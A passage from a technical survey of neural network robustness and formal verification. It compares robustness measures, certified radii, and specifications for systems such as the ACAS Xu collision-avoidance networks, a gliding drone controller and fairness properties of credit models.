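In the attack experiments, adding randomly perturbed copies to the training data left the small networks less robust than the baseline. An 18-layer convolutional network benefited from this augmentation, but less than from the other methods. Adversarial training clearly helped against attacks on standard and strong classification robustness, but it lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.2% to 85.1% on Fashion-MNIST and from 92.4% to 83.5% on GTSRB. Lipschitz training lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on Fashion-MNIST and did not lower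 it on GTSRB.

Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification definitions where possible, because they can impose contradictory requirements. If two training images of different classes differ by at most 0.2 in every pixel, their neighbourhoods of radius 0.1 overlap, and no network can give the shared images both labels. They prefer Lipschitz robustness for training and standard robustness for verification, though they concede that L is the hardest parameter to interpret. The warning about overlaps is fair, but their results show why standard robustness can't replace the classification property. The Lipschitz-trained clothing network satisfied standard robustness on every image, yet Marabou proved that its class stayed constant for only 34% of them. The verification results date from 2021 and come from networks with 30 hidden neurons, so the percentages are a poor guide to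 modern networks.

### One number for a whole population

Satisfaction turns a local property into a figure for a dataset by counting the inputs that pass. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) instead defines a "quantitative measure" of robustness, R, as the worst-case loss over the allowed perturbations, averaged over the data. Adversarial training tries to minimise R.

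With cross-entropy, the worst-case loss at x is below −ln η exactly when class y has a probability above η at every allowed x*. On the example network with ε = 0.2, the worst-case loss is 0.60, or −ln 0.55, so the lowest probability of class y is 0.55. Adversarial training therefore looks closer to strong classification robustness than to standard robustness, although Casadio and colleagues place it with the latter.

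Mądry and colleagues say that a network with R near zero is perfectly robust to the allowed attacks. Because R is an average, a small value still allows some failures, but only a limited number. A misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the network would have predicted the correct class if it had given that class more than half the probability. The share of inputs that an adversary can get misclassified is therefore at most R/0.69, or about 7% when R is 0.05.

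When R is larger, ranking two networks by it can even put the less robust one first. Suppose there are two classes and one network has a worst-case loss of 0.5 on every input. The correct class then always has a probability of at least about 0.61, so no attack succeeds. Another network has a worst-case loss of 0.05 on 80% of inputs and 0.75 on the rest. Its average worst-case loss, R, is 0.19, but attacks succeed on a fifth of the inputs.

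In practice R is estimated with an attack, so the estimate may be too low. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The attack ended at many different points, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. This reassuringly suggests that gradient attacks come close to the maximum loss, but as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't exclude isolated points with a much higher loss.

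Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, start from distances. Their pointwise robustness ρ(x) is the L-infinity distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. From it they define two statistics for a threshold ε:

adversarial frequency = Pr[ρ(x) ≤ ε]

adversarial severity = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε]

Frequency is the share of inputs that have an adversarial input within ε. Severity is the average distance from those vulnerable inputs to their nearest adversarial input, so a *smaller* number is worse. Confusingly, Bastani and colleagues speak of "high adversarial severity" when the number is low. They treat frequency as the more important statistic, and so does *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), which uses severity to distinguish models with similar frequencies.

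Severity is unreliable on its own because it can appear to get worse when a network improves. On the example network, ρ is 0.05 at (0.8, 0.3), 0.25 at (1, 0.5) and 0.625 at (1, 1). If those are the only three inputs and ε is 0.3, the frequency is 2/3 and the severity is 0.15. If retraining raises the middle value from 0.25 to 0.35 and leaves the others unchanged, the frequency correctly falls to 1/3, but the severity drops to 0.05 and so appears to get worse, even though no input has become easier to attack. Frequency is also incomplete, because it does not show which inputs fail. A frequency of 5% could mean scattered failures or failure on every stop sign.

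Both statistics also depend on how accurately we can estimate ρ. Bastani and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network is linear in the region around x where no ReLU switches on or off. Within that region, a linear program finds the nearest input at which the second-ranked class scores as high as the first. Since a closer adversarial input may lie outside the region, any error overestimates ρ and underestimates the frequency.

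On LeNet, a classifier of handwritten digits, with a threshold of 20 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, the older L-BFGS search gave a frequency of 1.32% and the linear program gave 7.15%. The fast gradient sign method found a single adversarial input among 10,000 test images. Bastani and colleagues then trained LeNet further on adversarial inputs, with these results:

| Network | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by linear program |
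|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| Trained on L-BFGS inputs | 0.99% | 6.97% | 12.4 |
| Trained on linear-program inputs | 1.12% | 5.03% | 11.7 |

The network trained on L-BFGS inputs is the best of the three when evaluated with L-BFGS, but it has hardly improved when evaluated with the stronger search. Bastani and colleagues call this overfitting to the attack. It is a strong reason not to evaluate a defence with the attack used to train it. The last row also has a better frequency but a worse severity, which may be due to the selection effect from the three-input example. A 23-layer network for CIFAR-10 did far worse than LeNet, with a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of only 2.82 brightness levels.

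### Random perturbations and random pairs

All of these measures assume an adversary, or at least the worst case. Researchers interested in accidental faults ask instead how likely a random perturbation is to change the answer. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the probabilistic robustness of x as

PR(x) = Pr[f(x*) = f(x)],

where x* is a random input from a chosen distribution within the allowed distance. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the correct class instead of f(x), as Webb and colleagues did in 2018, and counts a tie as a failure. Averaging PR(x) over the input distribution gives a figure for the whole network, which Zhao calls total statistical robustness.

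With uniform perturbations, this is almost the same quantity as constraint accuracy, which Casadio and colleagues dropped as misleading. Zhao considers it more practical than worst-case robustness for large models in benign settings, where the risk only has to stay below an acceptable threshold. They disagree mostly because they are asking different questions. A score of 96.3% on the example network is no use against an attacker, who will choose (0.7, 0.2). For a sensor with random noise, the score gives an estimate of the failure rate, provided that the noise follows the assumed distribution.

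The number of samples also limits how strong a safety claim can be. If 10,000 random perturbations produce no failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Webb and colleagues therefore used a sampling method designed for rare events, which moves towards the failures in stages. Another option is conditional value-at-risk, which averages the loss over only the worst few per cent of perturbations. On the example network with ε = 0.3, the worst 1% of perturbations all lead to class B, so this average reveals a problem that the 96.3% figure makes easy to overlook.

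In *PRBench* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, and often improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for it. Methods aimed at random perturbations had higher ordinary accuracy but lower worst-case robustness, so a good score under random noise is weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

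Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply probability to pairs of inputs. They argue that local robustness says nothing about inputs nobody selected, and that stability for every close pair in the domain is too strict for most real networks. Their alternative is a Lipschitz condition that may fail occasionally:

Pr[ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − γ

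Here x and x′ are independent draws from the input distribution, and γ is the tolerated failure rate. The proposed check joins two copies of the network and computes a region that contains every violating pair, and probably many harmless ones. It then samples from that region to estimate how likely a violation is. A positive answer is therefore statistical evidence, not a proof. Mangal and colleagues had not yet implemented or evaluated the method when they published it.

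The definition has two practical difficulties. First, the input distribution is usually unknown, as Mangal and colleagues admit. They suggest using a standard distribution instead, but the result then describes inputs that the network may never receive. Second, close pairs of inputs can be extremely rare. Two uniformly random points in the unit square are within L-infinity distance 0.1 of each other about 3.6% of the time. For two images of 784 uniformly random pixels, the chance is about 1 in 10⁵⁶⁵. Real images are far from uniform noise, but two independent photographs are still unlikely to agree that closely in every pixel, so the probability may mainly describe near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video.

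### Certified radii from a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz constant that holds for the whole network offers something that none of these averages can: a guarantee for each new input, at the cost of evaluating the network once. Brau and colleagues' tutorial of October 2026 explains how. Suppose that no score changes by more than L times the L-infinity size of the perturbation r. The winning score then falls by at most L·‖r‖ and any rival rises by at most L·‖r‖, so the class can't change while

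‖r‖ < margin / (2L).

The right-hand side is a certified radius, a distance within which the class provably cannot change. Under the L2 norm, the squares of the changes in the two scores add up to at most (L·‖r‖)². The margin shrinks most when the two scores each change by L·‖r‖/√2 in opposite directions, so the certified radius is margin/(√2·L).

On the example network, the margin at (1, 0.5) is 1. The L-infinity constant is 4, so the certified radius is 0.125, half the true distance of 0.25 to the nearest tie. Under L2, the constant is 2√2, which certifies 0.25 where the true distance is 0.316. The L-infinity bound is loose because it assumes that A falls and B rises as fast as possible at the same time, but lowering both inputs equally leaves B unchanged. Bounding the slope of the margin itself avoids this. That constant is also 4, and dividing the margin by it gives the true distance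 of 0.25. The same calculation also gives the true distances at (0.8, 0.3) and (1, 1).

For larger networks, finding L is the hard part. A fast method multiplies the constants of the individual layers, but the product can be much larger than L. Take the network from the first section that computes the larger of two numbers, relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2) − relu(−x2). The first layer can double a change, and the second can triple one because it combines three values, so the product is 6. The larger of two numbers never changes by more than the inputs do, so the true constant is 1, and using 6 would make any certified radius six times too small.

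Designers can avoid much of this problem by building networks with a known Lipschitz constant, usually 1, such as by keeping every weight matrix orthogonal so that it preserves lengths. Training then has to produce large margins, because tiny margins certify almost no robustness even when the constant is small. But a large margin alone doesn't show that a network is robust. In a comparison by Brau and colleagues on one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within an L2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

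More training data improves certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5%. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Randomized smoothing reaches a similar guarantee for any base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes under the noise, the vote can't change within an L2 distance of

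(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. As Zhao points out, random noise doesn't make this a form of probabilistic robustness, because the radius covers every perturbation inside it. Chance enters only because p_A and p_B are estimates from samples. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network.

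A certified radius shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If the network misclassifies x, it gives the same wrong label everywhere within the radius, so certified accuracy counts an image only if its prediction is both certified and correct.

The program that computes the radius can also contain errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known method of this kind. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST digits within a distance of 1.58, although adversarial inputs within that distance existed for most of them. A common source of such errors is the power method, which estimates a layer's constant by repeated multiplication and approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early makes the constant too small and the radius too large.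 If a method approaches the value from above, stopping early makes the radius smaller than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

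## Conditions on input and output written by domain experts

Robustness properties treat all nearby inputs alike, whatever the inputs mean. A domain expert can often write a more specific precondition and postcondition. In an output-range property, the precondition limits the input to a set X and the postcondition limits the output to a set Y. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) uses a box for X, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable, and defines Y by inequalities on the outputs, which can be joined with "and" and "or".

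More generally, X can be a polytope, a region with flat sides described by finitely many linear inequalities. On the example network, where score A is 2·relu(x1 + x2), let X be the part of the unit square where x1 + x2 ≤ 1. This condition relates the two inputs, which makes X a triangle. "Score A is at most 2" holds everywhere in X, but "score A is at most 1.9" fails at (0.5, 0.5), where score A is 2.

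### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example comes from aviation. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft (the "ownship") how to turn to avoid another aircraft (the "intruder"). Its developers started with a lookup table of over 2 GB, which may be too large for certified avionics hardware. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified properties of 45 small networks that could replace the table and need less than 3 MB in total. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs:

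- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The selected advisory is the one with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually select the class with the highest.

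Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but simulations can't rule out faults between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead checked ten properties. Property 1 says that if the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed limit:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691 ft, v_own ≥ 1,145 ft/s and v_int ≤ 60 ft/s, then score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500.

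Property 3 says that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network doesn't advise clear of conflict:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 ft, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 rad, ψ ≥ 3.10 rad, v_own ≥ 980 ft/s and v_int ≥ 960 ft/s, then score(clear of conflict) is not the lowest.

The table gives all ten in words, with the results.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, no answer on 4 |
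| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Not clear of conflict | Proved on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | Not clear of conflict | Proved on 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | Proved on 1 |
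| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Refuted on 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Proved on 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Proved on 1 |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a fault in the network, whose output there disagreed with the lookup table. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A later verifier, nnenum, settled property 7 by reporting a counterexample after about two minutes in tests by Alberti and colleagues.

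### Why engineers could write these properties

Each ACAS Xu input is a physical measurement, so an engineer can translate "straight ahead" into a range of angles. A photograph has no comparable range, because an aircraft straight ahead can produce countless combinations of pixel values, and limits on the brightness of individual pixels don't describe them. Having few inputs helps, but what the inputs mean matters more. One benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, uses networks with 400 to 800 inputs to estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component. The inputs are sensor readings over time, so Collins Aerospace could still write properties that require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the readings do.

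The ACAS Xu engineers also had the lookup table, from which they could see what a sensible advisory looks like in each region. The table is not a complete specification, because it covers only discrete points, and Katz and colleagues report that a network can sometimes outperform it. Katz and colleagues also left open whether following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

### A gliding drone

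Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues had no such table for the simulated drone they studied in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025). The drone is a few centimetres long, glides like the seed of the Javan cucumber and might one day carry weather or pollution sensors. It steers by shifting its centre of mass, which a network with 11 hidden neurons sets every half second on a scale from 0.181 to 0.193. The network takes as input two velocities, the rate of rotation, the pitch angle, the horizontal position x5 and the vertical position x6. It learned to imitate a conventional, hand-tuned controller over nine simulated flights.

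The drone should follow the line x6 = −x5. Ideally, Kessler and colleagues would have proved that it ends up within some small distance y* of the line from any starting state and stays there. Their tools couldn't do this, because the verifier Marabou doesn't support differential equations and CORA, which analyses the whole moving system, doesn't support unlimited time. They therefore wrote conditions for the controller alone:

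1. If x6 ≥ −x5 + y*, the output is at least 0.187, which pitches the drone down.
2. If x6 ≤ −x5 − y*, the output is at most 0.187, which pitches it up.
3. If the drone is within y* of the line and its pitch angle is between −0.786 and −0.747, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
4. If the drone is at most y* above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the output is at most 0.187.

A fifth property required robustness around the training points. The first four have preconditions that relate x5 to x6, so they describe polytopes that are not boxes, which some verifiers in the annual competition cannot handle.

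A smaller y* makes properties 1 and 2 stricter. Kessler and colleagues looked for the smallest value at which each network passed. They evaluated networks trained with ordinary training, adversarial training, DL2 and Gödel logic. The last two turn a logical formula into a training penalty.

| Training | Smallest y*, property 1 | Smallest y*, property 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 42 |
| Adversarial | 30 | 42 |
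| DL2 | 30 | 42 |
| Gödel logic | 27 | 42 |

The penalties used y* = 2, so even the networks trained for these properties were far from the target. Property 3 failed at every y* on the networks tested, and property 4 always held. Kessler and colleagues concede that the guaranteed region around the line is too wide to be useful.

The results for property 1 may be weaker still. In the data, x5 goes up to 41.7, and the highest starting value of x6 in the CORA analysis is 4.29. If that is also the highest x6 in the data, x5 + x6 never exceeds 45.99. No allowed input would then meet the precondition with y* = 46, so any network would pass. The identical values for property 2 suggest a similar explanation.

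Property 4's success is also suspicious. For a large enough y*, it overlaps with property 1, and the two together force the output to be exactly 0.187. Passing both is easy to explain if no allowed input meets property 4's precondition, or if the tested values of y* were small. Using the verifier to find a satisfying input for each precondition would have helped.

Some robustness queries timed out, and Marabou could not evaluate a network twice in one query, so a doubled network had to be built. CORA showed that the adversarially trained controller, unlike the ordinary one, finished within 2 of the line after 20 seconds, but only for starting states that differed in height alone.

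### Preconditions that are too narrow

The ACAS Xu formulas are often much narrower than their descriptions, so a slight change in the intruder's heading can take an encounter outside the proof. Property 4 requires ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, to be exactly 0. Property 6 describes an intruder that is "sufficiently far away", but its formula restricts ψ to an interval of 0.005 radians, or 0.08% of all headings. Property 3 includes headings from 3.10 to π but not those just above −π, although the two ranges meet at the head-on direction.

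Property 3 also applies only when the aircraft are within 1,800 feet of each other. At these speeds they close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would change the ownship's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. A violation would still be worth knowing about, but the proof doesn't cover greater distances, where an advisory could make more difference.

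### Thresholds, units and signs

In Ladner and colleagues' power-grid benchmark, networks predict how to run generators to meet demand at the lowest cost. The properties limit how far these predictions may violate physical and operating constraints, such as the maximum flow on a transmission line. The designers adjusted the permitted violation and the size of the changes in demand according to whether a simple projected-gradient attack easily found a counterexample. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs difficult problems, but it means a proof shows only that the violation stays below a limit chosen partly because the attack failed. A grid operator would need a limit based on what the equipment can tolerate.

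Units cause subtler errors, because networks usually take rescaled inputs and produce rescaled outputs instead of physical quantities. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. For property 1, Alberti and colleagues convert a score by subtracting about 7.52 and dividing by 373.95, so the limit of 1,500 becomes 3.99. If someone forgot the conversion, the verifier would check whether the original score stays below about 561,000, which it could probably prove without revealing anything useful. Rescaling may also have influenced the original thresholds. The speed limits in property 1 select exactly the top 5% of the ownship's speed range and the bottom 5% of the intruder's, which suggests that someone chose round numbers on the network's scale.

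Alberti and colleagues built the conversion into the network so that engineers could write the properties in physical units. This made verification harder. The verifier PyRAT had proved six of the ten properties in rescaled form, but finished only two of those with the conversion included. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that it had previously proved, apparently because of errors in the tool.

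The direction of a condition is also easy to get wrong. Property 2 says that clear of conflict must not have the *highest* score, which would make it the worst advisory. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead describes the property as forbidding clear of conflict as the best advisory, and counts an output as unsafe when clear of conflict has the lowest score. Under that reading, a network would fail for giving the sensible advice about a distant, slow intruder. The mistake may be only in the description, but a verifier would accept either version as input.

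The drone's robustness property contains a similar slip. A Lipschitz constant L* allows the output to change by at most L*·ε within distance ε, but Kessler and colleagues wrote L*/ε. With L* and ε both set to 0.00001, their formula allows a change of 1, which is at least as large as the controller's whole output range, so it is unsurprising that every training point passed. As printed, their code also compares the network's output with the recorded training output, so it may measure prediction error as well as robustness.

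Even a correctly written formula may not express what people want. After property 2 failed on 35 networks, Katz and colleagues reported that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues later treated the same kind of violation as unsafe and retrained networks to remove it. A verifier can't resolve this disagreement. Almost any violation can be excused after the fact, so anyone who accepts one should write the exception into the precondition and check the property again.

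Later users of a property can also drop its exceptions. Katz and colleagues did not apply properties 3 and 4 to three networks, which are used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds remain until the loss of vertical separation. Clear of conflict may well be the correct advisory in those situations, so a violation on these networks is not necessarily a fault. The 2026 competition checks both properties on all 45 networks, which is fine for comparing verifiers.

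### What the true properties leave open

A network could satisfy properties 1 to 4 while always advising a strong left turn. For example, it could ignore its inputs and always give strong left a score of 0, clear of conflict 1 and every other advisory 2. This satisfies the properties because the score for clear of conflict is below 1,500 and is neither the lowest nor the highest. These are the only properties checked in the competition for 40 of the 45 networks.

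Properties 5 to 10 are more demanding because they require different advisories in different situations, but each applies to a single network. The original study specifies the most properties (1, 3, 4, 5 and 6) for the network used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and no time is left before the loss of vertical separation. Together, their preconditions cover about 0.07% of the volume of that network's input space. Volume is a crude measure because real encounters are not spread evenly, but the network could be wrong almost anywhere in that space and still satisfy all five properties.

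Some control problems allow a property that covers every state. The cersyve benchmark, also in the 2026 competition, contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, a network called a safety certificate marks some states as safe. Verifiers must prove throughout a bounded state space that every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and that the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. If both conditions hold and the model of the system's motion is accurate, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. A certificate that marks no states also satisfies both conditions, so engineers have to measure how much of the state space the certificate marks as safe.

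## Properties that compare two runs: global robustness, monotonicity, fairness and invariance

The ACAS Xu engineers could say what the network should advise in a given situation. For loans, a bank can usually say only how two decisions should compare, as in the earlier examples of monotonicity and individual fairness. Checking such a property takes two runs of the network, but nobody has to know the correct answer for either. The general form is

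for all x, x′: if x and x′ are related, then f(x) and f(x′) are related.

The first relation is the precondition and the second is the postcondition. Different choices for the two give the following properties.

| Property | How the inputs are related | What the outputs must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness, strict | ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε | Same class |
| Global robustness, bounded change | ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ |
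| Monotonicity in input i | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, all other inputs equal | f(x) ≤ f(x′) |
| Semantic invariance | x′ = t(x) for a permitted transformation t | Same class |
| Individual fairness | Equal except for sensitive attributes, such as sex | Same class |
| Counterfactual fairness | x′ is what x would have been with a different sensitive attribute | Same class |
| Equivalence of f and g | x = x′ | f(x) ≈ g(x′) |

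Equivalence is the odd one out, because the second run uses a different network.

In *SMiLE*, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025) express several of these properties as lower and upper limits on how much each input and the output may differ between the two runs. For robustness, every input may differ by up to ε in either direction. For fairness, the sensitive attributes may differ freely and all other inputs must be equal. For monotonicity, one input may differ in one direction only, and the output limit is also one-sided. A program written for this template can switch between properties by changing a few numbers. The template can't express a Lipschitz condition, where the permitted output change depends on the distance between the inputs.

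### Joining two copies of the network

Self-composition is the formal name for joining two copies of a network so that a verifier can treat a pair of runs as one. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, add a small network before the copies to generate the pairs, and another after them to check the outputs. For the example network, with score A = 2·relu(x1 + x2) and score B = relu(x1 − x2) + 1.5 on the unit square, the construction for bounded-change robustness with ε = 0.05 works as follows:

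1. The joined network takes four numbers: x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and τ1 and τ2 between −0.05 and 0.05.
2. The first part outputs x and x′ = x + τ, with x′ clipped to the unit square. Clipping takes only minima and maxima, which ReLUs compute exactly, since max(a, b) = relu(a − b) + b.
3. One copy of the original network processes x and the other processes x′.
4. The last part outputs δ minus the largest difference between corresponding scores.

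The original network has the property exactly when this final number is never negative. This condition is an ordinary property of one run, with a box as its precondition. Here the property holds for δ = 0.2 and fails for any smaller δ. The added parts introduce no approximation, because they are built by hand rather than trained. The verifier must accept networks that branch and rejoin. Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN as one that does, but leave experiments to future work.

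Their formula for monotonicity requires input i to be at least as large in the second run as in the first, but mistakenly lets all the other inputs differ between the runs. If i is income, two applicants with the same income meet this precondition in either order, so they would have to get the same score whatever their debts. The score could therefore depend only on income. The network that generates the pairs has the same omission, so a verifier would check this much stronger property and probably reject every useful network. The formula and the generating network should both require the two runs to share all inputs except i.

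Joining copies also makes it easy to lose precision. On the unit square, score A ranges from 0 to 4, so a verifier that bounds each copy separately can conclude only that the two values of score A differ by at most 4. A verifier that tracks the difference between the copies finds the exact bound of 0.2, because the sums x1 + x2 differ by at most 0.1, a ReLU never enlarges a difference, and doubling gives 0.2. Most of the recent progress comes from tracking differences in this way.

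### Why strict global robustness fails, and two repairs

Strict global robustness requires local robustness at every input, which is too strong a condition. The example network assigns (0.9, 0.21) to class A with a margin of 0.03 and (0.9, 0.19) to class B with a margin of −0.03, so the property fails for any ε of at least 0.02. Pairs closer to the boundary show that it also fails for smaller ε.

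Every classifier that assigns at least two classes has this problem if its domain is connected, meaning it has no gaps. Suppose input u gets class A and input v gets class B. We can walk from u to v through the domain in steps shorter than ε. If the property held, no step could change the class, so v would get class A too. When the scores are continuous, they tie somewhere along the walk, and the inputs in a violating pair lie on either side of the tie. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) also conclude, in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, that only a network that assigns every input the same class can satisfy the property.

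Bounding the change in the scores avoids the problem, but it doesn't directly protect the class. In 2021, Leino and colleagues introduced GloRo, which keeps the condition on classes but adds a "not robust" output for when the network's two highest scores are too close. Two nearby inputs then violate the property only if they get different ordinary classes.

On the example network with ε = 0.05, the margin can change by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 between close inputs. Suppose the network answers "not robust" whenever the margin is from −0.1 to 0.1. Any input classified as A and any input classified as B then have margins that differ by more than 0.2, so the two inputs can't be close. The network answers "not robust" on about 8% of the unit square. A network that always gave this answer would also satisfy the property, so anyone reporting the proof also has to report the share of real inputs that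 get this answer.

Athavale and colleagues instead exempt uncertain predictions. They define the confidence of a prediction as its softmax probability and require that

if x and x′ are close and the confidence at x is above κ, then f(x) and f(x′) have the same class.

In the example, every input whose class leads by more than 0.2 (a confidence of about 0.55) keeps its class. About 16% of the unit square falls below that level.

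The condition applies even if the prediction at x′ is a near-tie. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found that networks that seem secure can violate it. They propose a symmetric version, which requires the same class only if *both* confidences are above κ. This lowers the threshold in the example to a lead of 0.1, or a confidence of about 0.525. The guarantee is weaker, because an adversary may still turn a confident approval into an uncertain refusal. That may be acceptable in the use the researchers intend, where people review uncertain decisions.

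### Proofs that may cover nothing

Confidence thresholds bring back the softmax, which verifiers usually avoid. The 2024 method approximates it with straight pieces. Apart from a small term for those pieces, the error in the confidence can reach

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

for n classes. This is 0 for two classes and about 0.17 for three. For ten classes it would be 0.5, so the method is limited to networks with few outputs.

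Athavale and colleagues trained four networks of up to 50 neurons on well-known datasets about people. The German Credit network, which sorts borrowers into good and bad risks, had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7. The verifier proved it robust at thresholds above 0.75 for every distance they tried, up to 1.

That second result may be vacuous. If a distance of 1 lets every input change across its whole range, all pairs of borrowers count as close, so if the network classified one borrower with a confidence above 0.75, it would have to give every other borrower the same class. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both classes. No borrower could then have a confidence above 0.75, and the proof would cover nobody. If the queries held categorical inputs fixed, this argument would apply only within each combination of categories.

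The Adult network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the Law School network predicts who passes the bar exam. Both networks passed at confidences above 0.5. With two classes, every prediction except an exact tie has a confidence above 0.5. A threshold of exactly 0.5 would therefore be equivalent to the strict property, under which the answer could change only between categories, if at all. The networks' accuracies of 77% and 94% don't rule this out, since always giving the more common answer can score well on unbalanced data.

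Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a low-confidence network can be vacuously safe, and suggest calibrating confidence as a remedy. As with the gliding drone, a more direct check is to have the verifier search for an input that meets the precondition, which here means an input on which the network's confidence exceeds the threshold.

### Monotonicity depends on the domain

The margin of class A in the example network is monotone in both inputs on the unit square, because both of its slopes are positive there. If the network assigns a point to class A, increasing the inputs within the square can't change that classification.

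On the larger square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, the same network isn't monotone. The margin falls from −2.5 at (0, −1) to −3 at (0.5, −1). When x1 + x2 is negative, the first ReLU is off and score A stays at 0, so raising x1 can only increase score B.

This could easily happen by accident, because engineers often rescale inputs to have a mean of zero, which makes about half the values negative. Someone who checks monotonicity only for non-negative inputs would then miss much of the domain. The opposite mistake is to include impossible inputs, such as a 25-year-old applicant with 40 years of employment, and reject a network for its behaviour on them.

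A monotonicity property must also specify which output it concerns. In the example, raising x2 within the unit square never lowers the margin of A, but it lowers score B where x1 is larger than x2. If a bank wants to ensure that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, it needs the margin to be monotonic, not each score.

### Invariance and equivalence

Semantic invariance requires the same answer for x and t(x), where t is a change that shouldn't matter. For example, a network that reads two interchangeable sensors should give the same class when someone swaps them. The example network violates this property because it gives class B to (0.9, 0.19) but class A to (0.19, 0.9), with a margin of 0.68.

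Since t determines the second input from x, a verifier needs to search only over x and any parameters of t, such as an angle of rotation. The outputs don't always have to be equal. For example, mirroring a road image should change the sign of a steering network's output angle, so the postcondition is f(t(x)) = −f(x).

The walking argument also applies to invariance. Suppose we require the same label after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, for every image in a domain that contains all rotated images. A chain of 36 such rotations turns a 6 upside down, and the label would have to stay the same throughout, so the network couldn't tell a 6 from a 9. A local version avoids this by requiring the same label only for rotations of up to 5 degrees from upright reference images.

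As an example of equivalence, suppose we change the factor 2 in score A to 1.9. On the unit square, the new score differs from the old one by 0.1·(x1 + x2), which is at most 0.2, so the two networks are equivalent within a tolerance of 0.2. But they can still predict different classes. At (0.9, 0.21), the new score A is 2.109 and score B is 2.19, so the predicted class changes from A to B.

VeryDiff, an equivalence checker by Teuber and colleagues, tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. If the two layers have weights W₁ and W₂ and constants b₁ and b₂, the difference before the ReLU is

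W₁(x − x′) + (W₁ − W₂)x′ + (b₁ − b₂).

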